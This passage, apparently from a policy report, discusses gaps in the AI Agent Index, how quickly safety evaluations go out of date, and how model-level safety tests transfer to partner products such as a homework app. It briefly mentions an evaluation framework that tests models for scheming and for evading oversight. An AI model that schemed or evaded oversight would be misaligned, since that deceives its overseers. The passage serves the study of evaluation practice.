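An empty entry in the AI Agent Index means only that the researchers found no public information. They used "None" for a confirmed absence and "None found" for everything else. They read documents in English and Mandarin, so they may have missed some in other languages. Companies could send corrections between 12 December and 11 January. By publication, 23% had responded in some form, but the researchers received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. A company with good published results had a reason to point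 them out, so the silence is weak evidence that few such results existed. But the deadline fell just after the holidays, and some companies may have ignored the email.

The results also go out of date quickly. Wan and colleagues assessed o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, which their makers have since replaced several times. The Agent Index stops at 31 December 2025, and its count of fields without information changed during editing, from the 198 that the University of Cambridge reported to 227 in the later paper. Neither index can show whether product testing improved in 2026, though Anthropic's later results for its Chrome extension suggest that it did in at least one case.

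Counting every agent equally may make the situation look worse than it is for the average user. ChatGPT has far more users than most of the business platforms, so one card from OpenAI can cover more people than ten from smaller companies. But both indexes leave out most of what partners build. The homework app, the bank's search tool and the talking speaker would all be too specialised for the Agent Index. Small companies have less money for testing and attract less attention from researchers, so published tests are probably even rarer among their products.

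A good model test can cover many products at once, so not every product needs a full report. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares companies' tests for scheming (deceiving people to pursue hidden aims). It describes five tests of a model's ability to evade oversight and seven of how well it understands its own situation. Having every partner repeat all twelve would be wasteful. If Alder's developer has shown that Alder has too little biology knowledge to be dangerous, the homework company can rely on that result, since its app adds no laboratory tools or scientific databases.

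A company that builds a homework app on another developer's model can't rely on the model's safety report to learn whether the app recognises a distressed pupil after an hour of conversation. The company might not know which results apply to its app, because one report can mix tests of the bare model, the model with filters and the finished chat app. Developers could fix this with little effort by labelling every result with the model version, the tools switched on and the filters in place. The company could then see which tests matched its app and focus its limited time on those that didn't.
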